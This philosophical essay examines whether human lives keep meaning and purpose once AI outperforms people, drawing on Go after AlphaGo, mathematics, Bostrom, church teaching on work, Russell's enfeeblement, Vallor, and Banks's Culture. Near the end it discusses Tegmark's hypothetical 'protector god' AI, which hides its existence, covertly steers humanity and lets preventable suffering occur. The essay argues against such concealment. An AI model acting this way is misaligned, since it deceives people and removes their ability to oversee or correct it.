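Lee Sedol retired from Go in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, because he could no longer be the best even if he became the top human player. In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he says that losing to AI meant "my entire world was collapsing". He had wanted to advance the game as well as win. He told Michelle Kim, for a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article (text also in Griffin (2026), *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*), that he learned Go as an art,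 but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

Many professional Go players do copy AI's moves. Kim reports that the first fifty moves of a game, where players once showed their personal style, are now often identical to what AI suggests. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches the program's choice 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5 per cent. Ke Jie, another champion who lost to AlphaGo, has called the repeated openings tiring and painful to watch.

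The same article describes gains for women, who had long struggled to get matches against the strongest men. AI gave them a training partner of the highest standard. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. Kim Chae-young, another leading player, says that analysing men's games with AI showed her that the men make mistakes, which "broke the psychological barrier". Fans still prefer to watch people. The commentator Park Jeong-sang says that games between AI programs are too complex for fans to follow and too flawless to be exciting.

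Whether humans have become better at Go is less certain. Scientific American describes research by Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that the quality of professional players' decisions hardly changed for 66 years and then began to improve after AlphaGo's victories. Players also introduced new moves earlier in their games. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a competitive player's analysis of the same data, concludes that AI has had only a minimal effect on human performance. The new moves do not refute Lee's complaint, since a move can be new to human play and still be copied from AI. Lee seems impressed by the results, though. In September 2026, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News, he compared the gap between his own play and Shin Jin-seo's to the distance between heaven and earth.

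In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo, the program he trains with. The Yangcheng Evening News, a Chinese newspaper, reports that he received a two-stone head start and lost the first game. Korea's Electronic Times reports that he won the other two. The head start fits Suits's account. An even match would have been hopeless, so the organisers lowered the obstacle until it was worth trying to overcome. People can adjust any game this way, however strong the machines become, because nothing outside the game depends on the result.

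### Mathematics and the value of results

Mathematics also has contests, but other people use its theorems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

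The medallists have an obvious interest in saying so, since they built their reputations partly on hard problems. Still, their point matters for the pessimist's second step. A mathematician who wants to understand a theorem still has work to do after a machine proves it, because the machine can't understand it for her. Go players are in a similar position. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, told Kim that top players can imitate AI's moves but have not yet worked out the general principles behind them.

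Understanding a machine's proof may give people less purpose than it seems to. A mathematician who studies one is closer to a student than a discoverer. A better machine could also explain the proof well enough for the mathematician to understand it in an afternoon, and the brain editing Bostrom describes would make that even faster.

Mathematicians can't keep their old achievements by controlling who gets the credit, either. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. If a mathematician only typed in the question, putting her name on the proof would not make it her achievement.

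Chess and Go show that the second step isn't true in general, because people achieve worthwhile things in them that nobody needs. How far this extends to other activities depends on whether the person would accept the result from a machine. It makes sense for a climber to turn down a helicopter ride to the summit. But a cancer researcher who turned down a cure so that she could find it herself would be doing something terrible. If she accepts the cure, she loses her purpose, and enthusiasm for chess can't restore it. A mathematician would accept a machine's proof, but might then spend a year trying to understand why it works.

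## Whether a life needs to be useful to have meaning

Suppose the cancer researcher accepts the machine's cure, retires, and finds that chess bores her. According to the last two steps of the pessimist's argument, her life now lacks meaning because it contains no worthwhile effort, and so it is not a good life. Bostrom answers both steps.

### Bostrom's two answers

His objection to the fourth step is that other goods could make up for a shortage of meaning. As Hammerton describes it, life in deep utopia could be full of pleasure and "heartrending beauty", and people's enhanced minds could take in far more of it than ours can. People could also stay active, because AI could design absorbing tasks to suit their new abilities, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". The researcher, for example, might spend a year on a mystery written just for her.

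Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against one another, and so suggests that beauty might compensate for lost meaning without showing that it would. This is a fair complaint about the book, but the fourth step looks doubtful even without a full theory of weighing. A surgeon who leaves a field hospital for an easier job near her friends probably makes her life less meaningful, but few people would say she has ruined it. The example is limited because her life still has plenty of meaning, whereas Bostrom's first answer has to work for someone whose life has hardly any.

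Bostrom's second answer is that the researcher's life may have meaning after all. He drops Metz's condition that a person directed towards the good must also produce value. He argues that a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her is also directed towards the good, and that utopia would give her more of them to love. An example would be an old cellist who can no longer play but listens to others with great understanding. Bostrom can count the listening itself as a source of meaning, whereas Metz would require it to lead to something of value.

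Bostrom builds this into a theory of "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Roughly, a purpose gives a person's life meaning if it covers much of her life and she has a strong reason to embrace it that comes from beyond her everyday existence. Serving God is the obvious example, and a believer could do that through worship without producing anything.

Hammerton considers the theory a reasonable contender but complains that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom gives someone who already agrees with Metz little reason to change their mind. Wolf's theory also poses a difficulty. Her fuller statement requires that a person be "able to do something about it or with it", where "it" is the thing the person loves. The cellist might meet that condition by talking about the performance with a friend, but the condition suggests that admiration alone is not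 enough.

Still, the cellist's listening seems to add some meaning to his life, and if it does, the third step is false as stated. But the pessimist can say that a life of appreciation has less meaning than one that also contributes, and Bostrom's answers do not rule that out.

### What the churches say about worth and work

Christian churches have long taught that a person's worth does not depend on ability. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education, treats intelligence as part of how people were made "in the image of God", but warns against valuing people for the work they can do. In its view, an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person all have full dignity. On this account, people do not earn their dignity by performing well, so they would not lose it if AI outperformed them.

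*Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published in 2019, also denies that economic contribution alone determines anyone's worth. Jason Thacker, who led that project, likewise bases human dignity on people being made in God's image in *The Age of AI* (2020).

This answers Harari's question of what would be so sacred about people who spend their days on drugs and computer games. Some people who don't believe in God will not be persuaded, although many secular philosophers also think people have a dignity that does not depend on their usefulness. But worth and meaning are different. A newborn has as much worth as a surgeon without having done anything that makes a life significant, and a man can be certain that God values him and still find his days empty.

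That is partly why neither church welcomes a world without work. *Antiqua et Nova* opens with God's call in Genesis to "till" and "keep" the earth, which comes before Adam and Eve disobey him, so work cannot simply be their punishment. It also repeats Pope Francis's warning that technology should not increasingly replace human work.

Leo XIV, his successor, chose his name partly with AI in mind, after Leo XIII, who wrote the Church's major letter on labour in 1891. In October 2026 he told associations of Vatican employees that AI cannot replace human work (EWTN News, *Pope Leo XIV to Vatican employees*, 2026). The next month, on a visit to Argentina, he called on governments to judge economic progress partly by whether people can get work (Open Magazine, *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Unregulated AI Threatening Jobs and Workers' Dignity*, 2026).

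The evangelical statement comes even closer to rejecting the scenario outright. It counts the unpaid ways people serve one another as work, and it opposes using AI to move toward "lives of pure leisure even if greater social wealth creates such possibilities". The reasons appear in evangelical writing on vocation. In *Every Good Endeavor* (2012), the pastor Timothy Keller stresses that there was work in paradise, and he draws on Martin Luther's idea that God cares for people through the ordinary work of their neighbours, such as the farmer and the milkmaid.

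Luther's idea is the less secure of these reasons once machines do everything better. If a machine would feed and nurse my neighbour better than I can, loving him seems to require letting the machine do it. Pope John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens* (1981) gives a more durable reason, that people become more fully human through working, whatever they produce. Someone could grow this way by tending a garden that nobody needs. This argument supports doing such work, but it gives a government little reason to protect jobs.

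Christianity also allows for a life that is not useful at all. In Luke's Gospel, Martha is busy serving while her sister Mary sits and listens to Jesus, who says Mary has chosen the better part. The saints in heaven are not needed to cure anyone. The churches therefore have a better case against being idle than against being unneeded, since a person nobody needs can still pray, learn and keep others company.

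### Losses that people may rightly grieve

Lederman was brought up to revere work, though he is not religious about it, and he admits that the thought of it ending sometimes fills him with dread. He still concludes that a post-instrumental world could be much better overall, because love of family and friends, and works of art nobody has yet imagined, would more than make up for the lost value of work.

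Lederman compares the loss of work to the decline of the dialects in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his in-laws live. Chestnuts once kept people there alive, and the dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and chestnuts that are dried and then boiled. Young people no longer speak these dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. Even the old do not want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. Yet Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for the dialects, and he expects to grieve for work in the same way.

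The comparison shows how someone can regret a change without wishing to reverse it, but it cannot establish that the gains would outweigh the losses, because having enough to eat is a much clearer gain than having better art.

Lucas Scripter, the philosopher who criticised the achievement gap, is less optimistic. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) challenges the common reply that people who lose their jobs can find meaning elsewhere, perhaps in something better. He accepts Susskind's point that the link between work and meaning depends on the society and the person. But he argues that this also weakens the optimists' case, because people alive now have grown up in a society built around work.

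Scripter relies on what he calls "thick" theories of meaning, which hold that a life gets its meaning from commitments and an identity that a person builds over years. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project, an undertaking so central to someone that it gives them a reason to go on living.

Suppose driving is a trucker's ground project, and self-driving trucks arrive more or less at once. He suffers what Scripter calls a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning. He can't recover by joining another haulage firm, because there has also been a "meaning wipe", in which a whole kind of source disappears. Playing music might be a good source of meaning for somebody else, but the trucker may have neither the training nor the interest, and the habits that made him love driving may make it harder for him to love anything else. Scripter accepts that people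 can form new identities, but he says this takes time and sometimes fails.

This argument is convincing about the trucker and explains why a basic income would not fully compensate him, but it gives the pessimist much less support. Scripter deliberately limits it to a transitional period in which many other people still have jobs. A girl born after trucks drive themselves will never build her life around driving one. On a thick theory, her life can get its meaning from whatever she grows up caring about instead.

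Lederman agrees that the next generation will manage. The two philosophers differ mainly in what they compare. Lederman compares whole worlds, and the one he judges better might still contain a trucker who never recovers. Both think the speed of the change matters a great deal. Lederman writes that a person can adjust to the washing machine and then the dishwasher over a lifetime, but that a century of progress in five years would be different. Scripter has some sympathy with proposals to slow AI down. If self-driving trucks were safer, though, a slower transition would protect some drivers' identities, but more people would die.

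Lederman also thinks there is one job no machine can take over, which he calls self-fashioning, or making oneself into a particular person with one's own patience, humour and taste. Someone who let AI design their character would not have fashioned themselves, even though the design might well be more charming than anything they could make on their own, just as someone who takes a helicopter to the summit has not climbed the mountain.

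He still dreads being left out. He says he is not a leading thinker, but he understands enough of human thought to feel part of a joint effort. He shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that even a gentle superintelligence would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". People could then love, learn and shape their own characters without knowing where their civilisation was going or having any say in it.

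### Losing the ability to steer

Some critics think the real danger is this loss of self-direction, and that focusing on usefulness distracts from it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the problem enfeeblement. Civilisation has lasted because each generation taught the next how to run it, which he estimates has taken about a trillion person-years of learning. Once machines can hold that knowledge and act on it, people have much less reason to acquire it. Russell points to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), whose characters live underground in the care of a machine they no longer understand, and to the pampered passengers of the film *WALL-E*. He thinks the remedy has to be cultural, because the machines would only be doing what people asked. He wants people to value ability and autonomy over comfort.

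Enfeeblement also makes it harder to assume the AI is safe, since people who understand nothing could not tell if it stopped serving them. The brain editing Bostrom describes might restore their knowledge overnight, but it is less clear what would make them want to use it.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is concerned with character as well as competence. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), in a passage quoted by Comment's *Seeing AI, Seeing Ourselves*, she objects to building and using AI "in ways that disable the humane virtues" because efficiency does not seem to require them. She draws on the Aristotelian view that people acquire virtues by practising them. On that view, a man who leaves every crying child and confused parent to a machine has few chances to become patient.

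This is a problem for Bostrom because his second answer relies on virtuous people who love the good, and his utopia may take away much of what makes people virtuous. He could reply that friendship would still require patience and honesty, and that AI could arrange demanding situations for people to practise in. The reply about friendship is better, because someone who comforts a crying child while knowing it is part of an exercise isn't practising kindness.

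Vallor (2024) also rejects the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes asking the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks the label hides what people care about in being human. AI has become far more capable since she wrote, but her point does not depend on what AI can do, because even if it does every task better, some parts of being human, such as missing a dead friend, are not tasks. Her point also does not depend on her view that an AI tool is "dark inside", because even if machines had feelings, their grief would not replace anyone else's.

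Her political worry is harder to answer. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror* quotes her fear of the "gradual erosion of human moral and political confidence in ourselves and one another". Vallor worries that people may stop trying to govern themselves while they still can, because they keep hearing that machines do it better, whereas Russell fears that they will become unable to. Today she can reply that this claim is often false. If AI outperformed humans at everything, it would be true, and people would need another reason to keep deciding for themselves.

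### The Culture and the hidden god

In his Fun Theory essays from 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky describes what would make a future worth living in. He argues that people should want better challenges, not just fewer of them, since adding a button that instantly wins a video game wouldn't improve the game. He also thinks people should keep growing more capable and that what they do should have real consequences for their lives.

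In *Amputation of Destiny*, one of these essays, Yudkowsky applies this standard to the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people are rich, healthy and free, but vastly intelligent machines called Minds run nearly everything. He objects that the Minds are the real protagonists and leave humans no important role. He would rather build an AI that is not a person, so that people remain the protagonists of their own story. In another essay, *Free to Optimize*, he suggests that such an AI might improve the background rules of life, much like changing the laws of nature, and then let people make their own way within them.

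Banks had anticipated much of this. His essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) describes human labour in the Culture as "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". People there also have political power, since anyone may propose a vote on any issue and everyone affected by the outcome, human or machine, may take part. In the novel *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks a Mind why he should write a symphony if the Mind could write one just as good. The Mind tells him to think like a mountaineer. Some climbers struggle for days to reach a summit and find a party that flew there for a picnic, but the climbers could have flown too if they had only wanted the view.

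That is a good defence of composing, and it is close to Suits's account of games, but it does not give the composer an important role. *Consider Phlebas* (1987) addresses the problem more directly. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless", which its machines share. So it sends agents to improve less fortunate civilisations. This concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky, because the Culture can feel useful only while somebody else is suffering.

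Even the humans who do this work may not be in charge of it. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored champion game player called Gurgeh travels to a cruel empire that awards power through a complicated game. His success helps bring the empire down, but the Culture's agents have manipulated him from the start, and he plays without knowing what purpose it serves.

The physicist Max Tegmark imagines something similar for the whole of humanity in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his "protector god" scenario, an almost all-powerful AI looks after people while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny. It hides so well that many doubt it exists. In his "benevolent dictator" scenario, everyone knows that the AI runs society, and most people approve.

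The protector god would be the better arrangement if feeling in control were enough, but people also want to have done things themselves. Suppose a town fights off an epidemic, celebrates its doctors, and later learns that the AI had secretly weakened the virus. The doctors would surely feel that they had lost something, even though they really had enjoyed the celebration. Nozick's experience machine prompts the same reaction. Keeping the AI's help secret only prevents people from finding out that they did not do the thing themselves.

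Tegmark also notes that, to stay hidden, the AI must let some preventable suffering happen, which raises the same question believers have faced about why God allows suffering. Where the AI holds back, people really are in charge and their efforts are needed. But a mother whose child died of a disease the AI could have cured would hardly accept that the town's sense of purpose justified the death. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's background rules if they leave diseases for people to conquer.

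So people should not insist on being in charge of everything, but merely feeling in charge is a poor substitute for being in charge. A third possibility is for the AI to help openly where lives are at stake and leave other matters to people, such as what their children learn at school or what their city looks like. The AI might plan a better city, but people could still reasonably refuse its plan, as Cowen expects them to do with questions of authority, because they want to live in a city they have chosen. They would have to accept the results when their choices were worse than the AI's.
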